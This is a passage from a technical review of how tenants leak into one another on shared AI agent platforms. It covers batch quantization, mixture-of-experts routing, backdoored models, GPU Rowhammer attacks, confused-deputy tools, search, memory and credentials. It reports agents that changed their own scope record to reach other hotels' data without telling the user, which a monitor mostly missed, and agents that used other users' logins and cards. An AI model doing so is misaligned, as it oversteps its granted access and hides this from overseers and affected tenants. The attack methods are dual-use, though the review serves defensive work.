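A separate index also prevents the cache from giving one firm's answers to another, which is a more basic problem than timing. If Alder and Birch ask similar questions about the same tender, a shared semantic cache can return Alder's answer to Birch, including Alder's figures. Delaying the response would not prevent this disclosure.

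## Shared inference batches and graphics processors

Even if a provider gives Alder and Birch separate prompt caches, its model server may compute their live requests together in one batch. An ordinary model uses all its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to produce each token, and the graphics processor spends more time fetching them from memory than calculating with them. Batching lets the server fetch the weights once and apply them to, for example, 32 requests, producing 32 tokens in little more time than one would take.

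If a server gave each tenant its own batches, the processor would fetch the whole model for a single token whenever Alder's agent had only one request in progress, which is usually the case. Providers therefore mix tenants, and Alder depends on the calculation itself to keep its text out of Birch's replies. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* that two requests generating replies in the same batch normally stay together until one finishes, because regrouping them would mean moving their stored vectors.

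### What a batch should guarantee

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, call the property that a batch should have non-interference: each user's output depends only on that user's input. If a batch holds the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and request $i$ receives the output $y_i$, then

$$x_i = x_i' \;\Rightarrow\; y_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) = y_i(x_1',\dots,x_n').$$

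In other words, the provider could replace every other request in the batch and Alder's reply would stay the same.

Ordinary language models come close to this. Each request has its own rows in a large table of numbers, multiplication by the weights treats each row separately, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens from the same request. Small differences still occur because computers round as they add and may add in a different order from one run to the next. *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) lists request order and server state among the sources of varying output in vLLM, even when the model always picks its most likely token. Such noise is a nuisance for people who test models, but Birch can't learn what Alder wrote from it unless the content of Alder's request affects Birch's output.

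### One rounding scale for the whole batch

Rounding can create exactly that effect. To save memory and time, many servers convert a model's intermediate values into small whole numbers, a step called quantization. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, and the server has to choose how far apart they are. Foerster and colleagues give the usual formula:

$$\text{scale} = \frac{\max - \min}{255}.$$

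Suppose the values in Birch's request run from −1 to 1. The scale is 2/255, or about 0.00784, and a value of 0.30 becomes 38 steps of that size, or 0.298. Alder's request then joins the batch, and one of its values is 4. If the server calculates a single scale for the whole batch, the scale rises to 5/255, or about 0.0196. Birch's 0.30 becomes 15 of these larger steps, or 0.294.

Something in Alder's text has changed Birch's result, even though Birch's text is the same. This effect, which Foerster and colleagues call Quantamination, can occur in every layer of the model.

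#### How much the experiments recovered

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use such changes to recover the other user's text. They hid passages of up to 20 tokens and ran each combination of model and text 100 times, with a limit of four hours per passage.

| Model | Hidden text | Runs finished in time | Tokens correct in finished runs | Average candidates tested per token |
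|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Wikipedia articles | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Wikipedia articles | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Wikipedia articles | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The accuracy of 99.6% to 100% leaves out every run that hit the time limit. If those runs count as failures, the attack on TinyStories recovered only 8 of 100 news passages. Foerster and colleagues expect real attacks to resemble the easier cases, because a model's own replies are the kind of text it predicts well.

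The assumptions favoured the attacker in other ways. Each batch held only two requests, one from the attacker and one from the victim. The attacker knew which model was running, could run a copy of it, and saw the probability the model gave to its most likely next token. All three models were thousands of times smaller than those behind commercial agents and ran on ordinary Intel processors.

A second experiment, on networks that recognise handwritten digits, shows how much the attacker depends on having the victim's image in its list of candidates. When the image was on the list, the attacker identified it in every trial on the two deeper networks. When it wasn't, the attacker guessed the digit correctly 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

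Noise is the main obstacle to the attack on a real service. Foerster and colleagues sent one short prompt 20 times through the relay OpenRouter, with randomness set to zero, and the reported probabilities still varied from run to run. They did not demonstrate the attack on a commercial service. Noise is not a reliable protection, though, because engineers keep trying to remove it to make models easier to test.

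#### Which settings are affected

| Software | One scale for the whole batch | One scale per token |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Default when the operator turns on 8-bit floating-point rounding at launch | Models prepared beforehand with a companion tool |
| SGLang | Optional setting | Default for its other 8-bit modes |
| ONNX Runtime | Default for dynamic rounding | Not listed |
| PyTorch | Default for dynamic rounding | Not listed |
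| DeepSpeed | Not listed | Default |

Scales that the operator fixes in advance are also safe, because no live request can change them. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM uses fixed scales by default.

The fix is to calculate a separate scale for each token. Alder's 4 then changes only the scale of its own token, and Birch's 0.30 stays at 0.298. Unlike most defences in this field, this one usually has no drawback. Foerster and colleagues report that separate scales preserve accuracy better and can be faster on modern graphics processors because they don't require comparing values across the whole batch. Operators therefore have little reason to keep the shared setting.

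### Competition for experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model grow without using all its weights for every token. Some designs limit how many tokens one expert can take from a batch. If Birch's tokens fill an expert that Alder's tokens are routed to, the expert doesn't process Alder's tokens, and Alder's output changes.

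Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could use this competition to alter another user's output in the same batch, or to degrade it by denying access to experts. They describe the work as a proof of concept in a toy setting. Altered output would be worse for Alder than degraded output, because a wrong figure in a bid may look no different from a right one.

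In a second project, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues used the competition to read another user's prompt. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports recovering the whole prompt from a two-layer version of the Mixtral model, at an average of about 100 queries per token. The attacker needed to control the other contents of the batch and their order, and needed a copy of the model to compare results with. The attack also relied on a form of routing called expert choice and on how a particular piece of software broke ties.

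In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch, so tokens from different tenants compete by design. In the more common token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for that token. Token choice breaks non-interference only if tokens are dropped when an expert is full. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from late 2024, states that the model drops no tokens during inference. Neither published attack works on a model that drops no tokens.

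The risk therefore depends on two settings, the routing rule and the capacity limit. A customer that runs an open model itself can check both. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish either, so Alder would have to ask. Even without a capacity limit, a crowded expert may take longer to finish, which may delay Alder's reply.

### Models that someone has altered

In the cases so far, information passes between requests by accident. Küchler and colleagues examined what happens if someone deliberately changes a model's structure to connect requests. The altered model behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger. The attacker can then use their own request to receive, replace, or steer the victim's reply.

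Copying or replacing a reply works every time once the trigger is active, because the altered model moves data from one place in the batch to another. Steering doesn't always work. In tests on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the best settings made the model repeat the victim's question in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for unaltered models.

The attacker has to change the model before the provider installs it, which an ordinary tenant can't do. The attacker also can't choose who shares a batch, so Birch would struggle to target Alder in particular. Küchler and colleagues think that code review makes such tampering harder inside the leading laboratories, and that the main risk is copies that third parties convert or adapt and then publish. A small platform that downloads such a copy of an open model from a public site is most exposed.

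#### Checking a model before using it

Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that can prove non-interference. It gives each user in the batch a number and follows those numbers through every operation in the model. For each value, it stores the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the checker combines their labels:

$$(a_1, b_1) \star (a_2, b_2) = \big(\min(a_1, a_2),\ \max(b_1, b_2)\big).$$

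If Alder is user 1 and Birch is user 2, a value that depends only on Alder has the label (1, 1). If the model adds any of Birch's data to it, the label becomes (1, 2), and no later operation can make the two numbers equal again. The weights have a neutral label because they belong to nobody. If every part of Alder's final output still has the label (1, 1), nothing from Birch has reached it. Storing two numbers instead of a full list of users keeps the check manageable, and checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

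Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. It proved 361 of them free of leakage within a batch, found leakage in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. To reach a result, the checker needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the model, and new operations appear constantly.

None of the 269 leaks looked deliberate. All came from an operation that calculates one rounding scale across the whole batch, the same fault that Foerster and colleagues later exploited. Küchler and colleagues thought such leaks might be hard to exploit, and Foerster's results suggest they are for large services but not for small models under favourable conditions.

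A proof covers only the exact input sizes that the checker examined, so an operator has to check every version it plans to run. It also assumes that the server around the model works correctly, and it does not cover timing. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes how faulty or hijacked server software could make the graphics processor use one request's stored vectors in everybody else's replies. It proposes tracking, on the processor itself, which user each piece of data belongs to. This would complement the proof, which is done before launch, by checking the system while it runs.

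### Sharing the graphics processor itself

Birch's agent can end up in a batch with Alder just by sending prompts. The attacks that follow require the attacker to run its own program on the graphics processor. An agent whose sandbox includes part of a graphics processor can do this, as can a customer who rents part of one directly, but an agent that only queries a hosted model can't.

#### Data left in memory

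In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) that graphics processors from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs, so one program could read what the last had left. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to follow another user's conversation with a language model across the boundary between two containers.

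On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question to a seven-billion-parameter model. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker had to be on the same machine and listening while the victim's model was running. The attacker's copy of the model's output contained some errors. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* describes the attacker picking up "Facebook" where the model had written the name of another technology company.

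Vendors issued updates, and programmers can also write their code to clear local memory before it exits. Nvidia, which supplies most of the graphics processors in cloud data centres, was not affected.

Clearing the graphics processor doesn't remove every copy of a prompt. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted marked strings in prompts to a model that ran partly on a graphics processor. They found nine of the strings in the host's main memory immediately after one request, and all sixteen after two more. The researchers searched a snapshot of the host's memory, which another tenant normally can't take. But attacks like Rain and sandbox escapes can give a tenant access to such memory, and the tenant could then read old prompts left there.

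#### Signals from contention

Programs that share a graphics processor compete for its caches and memory, much as virtual machines compete for an ordinary processor's cache. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which this competition revealed screen contents and model details. *SparLeak* (2026) reports a leak from sparse attention, which saves time by using only selected parts of the earlier text. The selection depends on the text, so the pattern of memory use probably does too. The Cloud Run attack exploited the same weakness.

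Operators can reduce contention by dividing the device or by not sharing it.

#### Bit flips

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. Accessing one row of a chip very frequently can drain charge from the rows beside it and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have known of it in ordinary computer memory since 2014. An attacker can use it to change data it has no permission to access.

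*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such bit flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced only eight flips, but a single flip in another user's model cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points across five image-recognition models, in one case from 80% to 0.1%. The two users took turns on the same card, and error correction was off.

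Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. Nvidia recommended turning it on, and AMD gives similar advice for its GDDR6 cards in *GPUHammer*. On the A6000, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows models by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

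More serious attacks followed in April 2026, when two independent teams announced GDDRHammer and GeForge, which used bit flips to take control of the whole host from a graphics card. According to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026), both require the host's IOMMU to be off, which is the default on many machines. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

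GPUBreach took control of the host with the IOMMU on. It also let one program read and change everything in the card's memory, including other users' data. The researchers copied secret encryption keys and a language model's weights, and reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models to zero by changing shared program code. Google paid them a $600 reward.

Turning on error correction stopped all of these attacks, but it did not stop GPUThor, published in August by the same Toronto group as GPUHammer and GPUBreach. With error correction off, GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With that many flips, some fall so close together that error correction can't fix them.

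On an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused an error about once an hour that the card couldn't repair. Each of these errors stops every program on the card, and a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover. If recovery takes the full 20 minutes and the next crash comes an hour later, tenants lose a quarter of their time. GPUThor also took control of the host with error correction on. This takeover was shown only on the A6000, with no other tenant present, and took about four days of preparation.

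| Attack | Nvidia cards | Effect | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Damages another tenant's model | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Takes control of the host | Error correction or an active IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Reads and changes other tenants' data, and takes control of the host | Error correction |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Crashes the card, and takes control of the host despite error correction (shown on the A6000) | No complete software fix |

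OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarises Nvidia's August advice. Nvidia advises operators to turn on error correction and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how tenants share cards. It also recommends its data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update can't fix the fault, because it lies in the memory chips. Monitoring helps, but it can miss the rare case in which the card tries to correct three wrong bits and produces a different wrong value.

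The risk depends heavily on the type of memory. The large models behind most commercial agents usually run on data-centre cards with HBM, a stacked type of memory. The Toronto group found no flips on the HBM cards it tested. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) raises the possibility of the attack reaching the A100, an older data-centre card. Lin and colleagues write that a triple error would also defeat the A100's error correction, but nobody has produced one on that card. The immediate risk is to smaller providers that divide workstation cards among customers.

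#### The software that connects the device

A container can't use a graphics processor until software on the host connects the two. That software has broad privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can let code in the container escape to the host, even if the chip has no fault. Nvidia's version, the Container Toolkit, has had two serious flaws of this kind, both reported by the security firm Wiz.

The first, CVE-2024-0132, let a malicious container image reach the host's files, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.16.2 in September 2024. The second, CVE-2025-23266, let a container run commands with full control of the host, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. On a host that serves several tenants, either flaw would have exposed all of them. Both are easier to deal with than GPUThor because an operator can close them by updating, but they are easy to overlook on a machine that nobody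 maintains.

### Turns, partitions and whole devices

Providers have several ways to divide a graphics processor, and they differ in how much of the device two tenants share.

| Arrangement | What tenants share | Main weakness | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole device, in turns | Several tenants' data stays in the same memory chips | Low |
| Running at the same time | The whole device, at once | As above, with direct contention | Lowest |
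| Hardware partitions | The chip and its connection to the host | Some shared parts remain | Moderate, because partition sizes are fixed |
| Whole device | Nothing on the device during the rental | The host may still serve other tenants | High for small customers |

Under time-slicing, each tenant's program has its own map of the memory it may use, and the hardware blocks access to anything else. GPUBreach corrupts that map. Programs that run at the same time through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service also depend on memory maps that a bit flip can alter.

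Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one data-centre card into as many as seven hardware partitions, each with its own processing units and its own share of the cache and memory. This removes most contention, and a program that fills its own partition can't take memory from the others. But Zhang, Allen and colleagues reported in 2023 that the partitions still shared a small cache for memory addresses, through which two cooperating programs could pass messages. This is a much weaker result than reading the data of a program that isn't cooperating.

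The bit-flip studies provide little evidence about partitions. GPUBreach left them out because they are mainly found on cards with HBM, where nobody had demonstrated the attack. Partitions therefore look safer than time-slicing, but part of the advantage comes from the better memory on those cards. From the A100 onward, Nvidia's data-centre cards can also confine an unrepairable memory error to the program that triggered it, so one tenant's crash need not stop the others.

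A tenant that rents a whole graphics card doesn't share it with other tenants. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing one card between tenants who don't trust each other. But the previous customer's data may still be in the card's memory if the provider doesn't clear it, and one host often has several cards. If Birch rents one card and Alder rents the card beside it, an attack that takes over the host reaches both. Renting a whole card gives full protection only if the tenant also has the host to itself, or if the barrier between the card and the host stops the attack.

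As with a dedicated host, an operator that rents a whole graphics processor pays for its idle time. If Alder uses the card for six minutes in every hour, the card is idle 90% of the time, and Alder pays about ten times the price of a perfectly divided share. A one-seventh partition would be closer to what Alder needs.

Most agents can avoid the choice. Alder's pricing script runs well on an ordinary processor, so its sandbox doesn't need a graphics processor. If the platform reserves whole cards for its own model servers and lets no tenant's code run on them, Birch's agent can't flip bits or read leftover data there. Its requests can still share a batch with Alder's, and it can still overload the server.

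### Overload and fair shares

A model server can compute a limited number of tokens per second, and its memory can hold the stored vectors of a limited number of requests. Agents strain both limits by running tasks in parallel and sending long, repeated prompts, so Birch can delay Alder's bid without meaning any harm.

Suppose a server can process 12,000 tokens a second. Alder and four other small tenants each need 1,000. Birch's agent starts a large job and asks for 35,000. The provider can respond in several ways.

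| Rule | Alder receives | Birch receives | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all requests in order of arrival | 300 | 10,500 | 0 |
| Limit every tenant to 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share fairly | 1,000 | 7,000 | 0 |

Under the first rule, each tenant receives 30% of what it requested, so the tenant that requests the most receives the most. A fixed limit protects Alder but wastes capacity that Birch could have used. Fair sharing meets the small requests in full and gives Birch the rest. If the other tenants later need more, Birch's share shrinks.

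The Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler that Sheng, Cao and colleagues proposed in 2024, counts the tokens a server has processed for each tenant. Output tokens count for more because they take longer. When there is room in the batch, the server chooses a request from the tenant with the lowest count. A tenant can't build up priority for a later flood of requests by staying idle, because the server raises that tenant's count to match the others when the tenant returns.

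Limiting each tenant's tokens works better than limiting its requests. If each tenant may send 60 requests a minute, an agent that sends 100,000 tokens each time uses a hundred times as much of the server as one that sends 1,000. A long prompt also makes the other tenants in the batch wait while the server processes it. Many servers therefore split long prompts into pieces and generate tokens for other tenants between pieces.

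Like several of the placement rules, fair sharing depends on controlling who can open accounts, since Birch could get five shares by opening five accounts. It also doesn't distinguish between principals who use the same account. If Alder resold its agent to other hauliers, it would need its own fair-share rule to stop one busy haulier from using up Alder's whole share.

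## Shared tools, memory and credentials

Alder's and Birch's agents can have separate hosts, prompt caches and graphics processors and still share a tool server, document search, memory store, file store and vault for access tokens. Each of these services needs access to every tenant's data, so only a check in the service's own software, such as a filter on a database query, prevents Birch's agent from accessing Alder's price sheet. Limiting which network addresses a sandbox can reach doesn't help, because both agents have permission to call the service.

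Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools. The server lists its tools and the arguments each one accepts, and the model writes the calls. Asana, which sells project-management software, runs an MCP server at a single public address, and every user has to log in with an Asana account before an agent can use it.

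### The confused deputy

This kind of failure takes its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company whose customers shared its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, let customers name a file for its debugging output. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* explains that the compiler also had permission to update the billing file, which customers could not access. If a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

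Every access check passed. The compiler had permissions from both the system and the customer, and the operating system could not distinguish which it was using. The classic remedy is to require the customer to pass the permission along with the file name, so the compiler never uses its own authority on a customer's behalf.

An agent makes the problem worse than a compiler does, because a compiler follows its code, while text an agent reads can influence whose data it asks for. *The Stochastic Deputy* defines the agent's version of the problem by three properties. The agent has more authority than the current request needs, it chooses how to use that authority by a process that can give different results each time, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

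Suppose a bookkeeper called Cole keeps the accounts of both Alder and Birch and has one login that covers both. Cole's agent is working on Alder's invoices, and its accounts tool takes the client's name as an argument. One invoice contains text asking for a comparison with Birch. If the agent then requests Birch's accounts, the server checks whether Cole may see them, finds that Cole may, and returns them. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can therefore try to reach everything that the login covers:

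$$\text{Reachable}(p)=\bigcup_{t\in\mathcal{E}(p)}\text{Rows}(t).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(p)$ is the set of tenants whose data person $p$ may see, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ is the data of tenant $t$.

### Letting the agent name the tenant

*The Stochastic Deputy* reports 373 trials of this situation with eight model configurations. Each agent worked for a user who could see three hotels but was dealing with only one. In the main test, the user also asked for another hotel's figures and gave an ordinary-sounding business reason. The paper compares three designs.

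| Tool design | Trials | Agents seen trying to read another hotel's data | Leaks through the tool | Leaks by another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent names the hotel, and the server checks the user's permission | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| The tool has no argument for the hotel | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| The agent names the hotel, with a standing instruction to stay with the current one | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

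With the first design, the server served all 26 attempts even though it was working correctly. In the other 15 trials, all with versions of GPT-5.6, the agent declined to try.

The researchers counted any data from a hotel other than the current one as a leak. These 26 cases may not all have been leaks, since the user had permission to see both hotels and might have wanted the comparison. But the server could not have distinguished an honest request from one that a stranger had planted.

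The standing instruction worked in all 33 trials, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 10%. In other tests, which used the first design and blatant injected commands, the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5 obeyed in none of 26 trials and GPT-5.6 in none of 30, whereas GPT-5.4 mini obeyed in 18 of 36 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27 of 36. A platform that switches models could therefore lose its protection without changing its own code.

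After the argument was removed, tool calls could no longer specify another hotel. However, the test system kept the record of each agent's permitted scope where some agents could change it, and 12 of the 56 agents bypassed the interface. Eleven used Gemini and one used GPT-5.4 mini, and none mentioned the bypass in its answer to the user. The researchers' first monitor detected only five of the 12. In some other trials, the log identified the wrong agent because it recorded the credential's owner rather than the agent that presented it.

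The scope therefore has to come from a credential that the agent can't alter. A signed token meets this condition because any change invalidates the signature, and the agent doesn't have the key to make a new one. The researchers sent seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials to the hotel company's live server, which refused all of them. They did not test whether the server accepted a valid token.

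### From the login to the database

The full design in *The Stochastic Deputy* carries the scope from the login to the data without letting the agent influence it.

1. The identity provider, the service that handles logins, issues a signed token listing the tenants that the user may see.
2. A gateway removes any other statement of identity from the request, and the server verifies the token's signature.
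3. The tools offer no argument that could reach a tenant outside the token's list.
4. A layer below the tools adds a tenant filter to every database query, so a programmer who writes a new tool can't forget it.
5. The same filter applies to every table that the query combines with the first. In one pair of tables in the hotel system, 15.72% of rows led to a record belonging to another hotel, often because a returning guest had stayed there before. A filter on the first table alone would have disclosed names and telephone numbers.
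6. A single function masks contact details and dates of birth in all results before they reach the agent.

The fourth step can happen in the database or in the application. If someone bypasses the filter, the database version returns an error, while the application version exposes every tenant's data. The hotel company uses the application version, and the researchers tried the database version only on a local copy.

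The application version was also slower for users with many tenants. A query took about 1.1 seconds with ten tenants and 10 seconds with fifteen, when the database switched to a less efficient search plan. The database version took 1.5 seconds with twenty tenants. With three tenants, the application version took 452 milliseconds, while a query with only the basic tenant filter took 65 milliseconds, but most of that difference came from a missing index that the company could add.

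Opening a new database connection for each request took another 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. The company accepts this delay because a reused connection could carry one tenant's scope over to the next. The test connected over a private network link, so a server close to its database should connect faster.

The evidence comes from one company's system, and three of the four researchers work for that company. The researchers tested the live filters with only one real user's permissions, and they argue that the design is secure but do not formally prove it. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant label. The filter hid those rows from everyone, which is safe but can make totals wrong.

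The design lets an agent reach every tenant its login covers, even when the current job concerns only one. This matters a great deal to Cole's clients, because an ordinary token for Cole would list both Alder and Birch. In the trials of the second tool design, the scope contained a single hotel. To get the protection measured in those trials, the platform would have to issue a token for Alder alone when Cole starts work on Alder's invoices.

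A token vault like Anthropic's would also become a confused deputy if it chose tokens by a customer name that the agent supplied instead of by the session's verified identity.

### Document search

Many agents find documents with a search that ranks passages by how closely they match a query. Alder and Birch are bidding for the same grain shipment, so the best match for Birch's question about diesel surcharges may well be Alder's pricing memo. Ownership does not affect the ranking. The semantic caches described earlier can return another tenant's answer for the same reason.

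*Securing the Agent* expresses the remedy as a second condition on the search. For a query $q$ from user $u$, the results should be

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d)=\text{permit}\},$$

where $D$ is the whole collection, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the access policy. The system labels each document with its owner when it arrives. It then checks whether the user may search a collection at all, and removes any passage that the user may not read before the model sees it.

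In a test on 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants, 98% to 100% of 300 queries aimed at another tenant's documents returned some of them without the access check, and none did with it. Of 90 prompt injections, 62% to 80% retrieved another tenant's text without the check, and none did with it. With the check, the result didn't depend on the model's ability to resist manipulation, because other tenants' text never reached it.

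The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including about 14 to confirm the user's identity with a separate server. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so a user wouldn't notice the added delay.

Filtering search results by owner can make a search useless if the database does it only after fetching the best matches. One database in the tests fetched five times as many matches as it needed from all tenants, then discarded those that the user couldn't read. It found all the relevant passages in a collection of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000, because other tenants' passages had taken nearly all the places among the fetched matches. No data leaked, but Alder's agent would have failed to find Alder's own documents. Databases that apply the owner filter during the search avoid this problem.

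The tests found no leakage even when the customer's own program called the search, but a customer who alters that program could skip the check. Running the whole agent loop on the provider's server prevents this, but added about three seconds to each answer. Either way, the method depends on correct ownership labels. If someone files Alder's memo under Birch's name, the check will let Birch retrieve it.

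### One agent's notes in another agent's memory

Long-term memory lets an agent reuse what it learned in earlier sessions. If several principals share the memory, one principal's text can change what another's agent does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often this happens when no one intends harm. For example, one user asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores this definition. Another user, who means the calendar year, later asks the same question and gets the wrong number.

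Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired them with related tasks that the agent otherwise completed correctly. They also tested a defence in which a language model removes personal conventions from each interaction before the system stores it.

| Shared state | Later tasks affected | Affected after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
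| Hospital records, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Workplace chat | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well for chat because the convention existed only as text. The hospital agent also stored the code it had written, and the convention remained in that code after cleaning. Many failures were hard to notice. On the eICU records without cleaning, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers and 2% were missing answers.

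These rates don't show how often contamination happens in ordinary use, since Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose related tasks. They also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, all 20 models tested were susceptible to contamination from state that persists between sessions, at rates from 20% to 100%. Whether the contamination lasted depended on its type, not on the model's size.

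Contamination can also be deliberate. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an attacker poisoned a shared memory using only ordinary queries, so Birch might not need special access to plant a false note about fuel surcharges. Removing the memory feature may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of agents that had received harmful goals in their instructions. When the researchers disabled the memory feature, some agents passed those goals on through shared files.

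#### Another user's password

A shared memory may also contain logins. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would retrieve and use other users' logins in a simulated set of apps with 99 users and 763 stored logins. When an agent searched the pooled memory, it received another user's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed, but it rarely used one. A DeepSeek model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs with the notes as retrieved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

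The risk rose sharply when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's. In those cases, all seven tested models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in 11% to 43%. In 29 runs, the agent passed the test's official check while acting in the wrong account. One of these agents bought earbuds with another user's saved card, which a platform that measures only task completion would count as a success.

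Writing the owner's name into each entry reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Instructing the agent to use only the requester's logins helped much less. When entries named no owner, Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong login in 31 of 35 runs without the instruction and 25 with it.

However, a name in the text doesn't control access. When So and colleagues labelled another person's login with the requester's name, two models used that login in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and the format. The system must therefore take the label from the verified session in which it stored the entry. Of the measures tested against exposure, only a separate store for each user kept other users' logins from reaching the agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that separate stores, a filter by owner and a final check on the retrieved text each blocked this kind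 of disclosure in another set of experiments with invented users.

#### How memory systems lose track of owners

Two teams found ownership errors in their memory software. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes one case, in which the software extracted facts from users' notes but didn't copy the owner's name to the new entries. It treated entries without an owner as belonging to the whole system, so a fact from one user's private note could reach everyone. The developers found the error before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code.

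*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that divided each tenant's agents into groups. When an agent requested a record by its number, the service identified the agent but checked only whether the record belonged to the agent's tenant. An agent could therefore read another group's records without permission. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

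The service has to check the principal as well as the tenant. Otherwise, if Alder resold its pricing agent through one account, each haulier's agent could read the other hauliers' records.

Shared agent systems can't rely on the model to decide who may see what. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests for accidental leaks between users of one shared agent system, including leaks through memory and through messages between agents. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even leading models failed to reliably restrict information to the users allowed to have it.

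### Exposures outside the laboratory

The best-documented case on an agent platform is a bug at Asana, not an attack. On 4 June 2025, Asana found that the bug, in its MCP server, could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), the company wrote that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server, which leaves open whether anyone actually saw another organisation's data. What could leak depended on the permissions of the person using the server. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk and gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the exposure at about a month. Asana took the server offline, and its status updates, copied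 in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), show the server working again on 17 June.

A 2023 ChatGPT leak is an older but clearer example, because users did receive other people's data. According to tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a cancelled request left data behind in a shared connection, and the next request on that connection received the previous user's response. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers leaked for nine hours. Again, nobody attacked the service. The hotel company uses new connections, though they are slow, to prevent this kind of mistake.

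In February 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP software kit for the TypeScript language disclosed a similar flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) reports that a reply could go to the wrong client if an operator reused one server or connection object for several clients. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. Operators can avoid the flaw by using a later version and creating separate objects for each client. The advisory does not report any known theft, but many tool servers are built on the kit, so one mistake in it could affect many of them at once.

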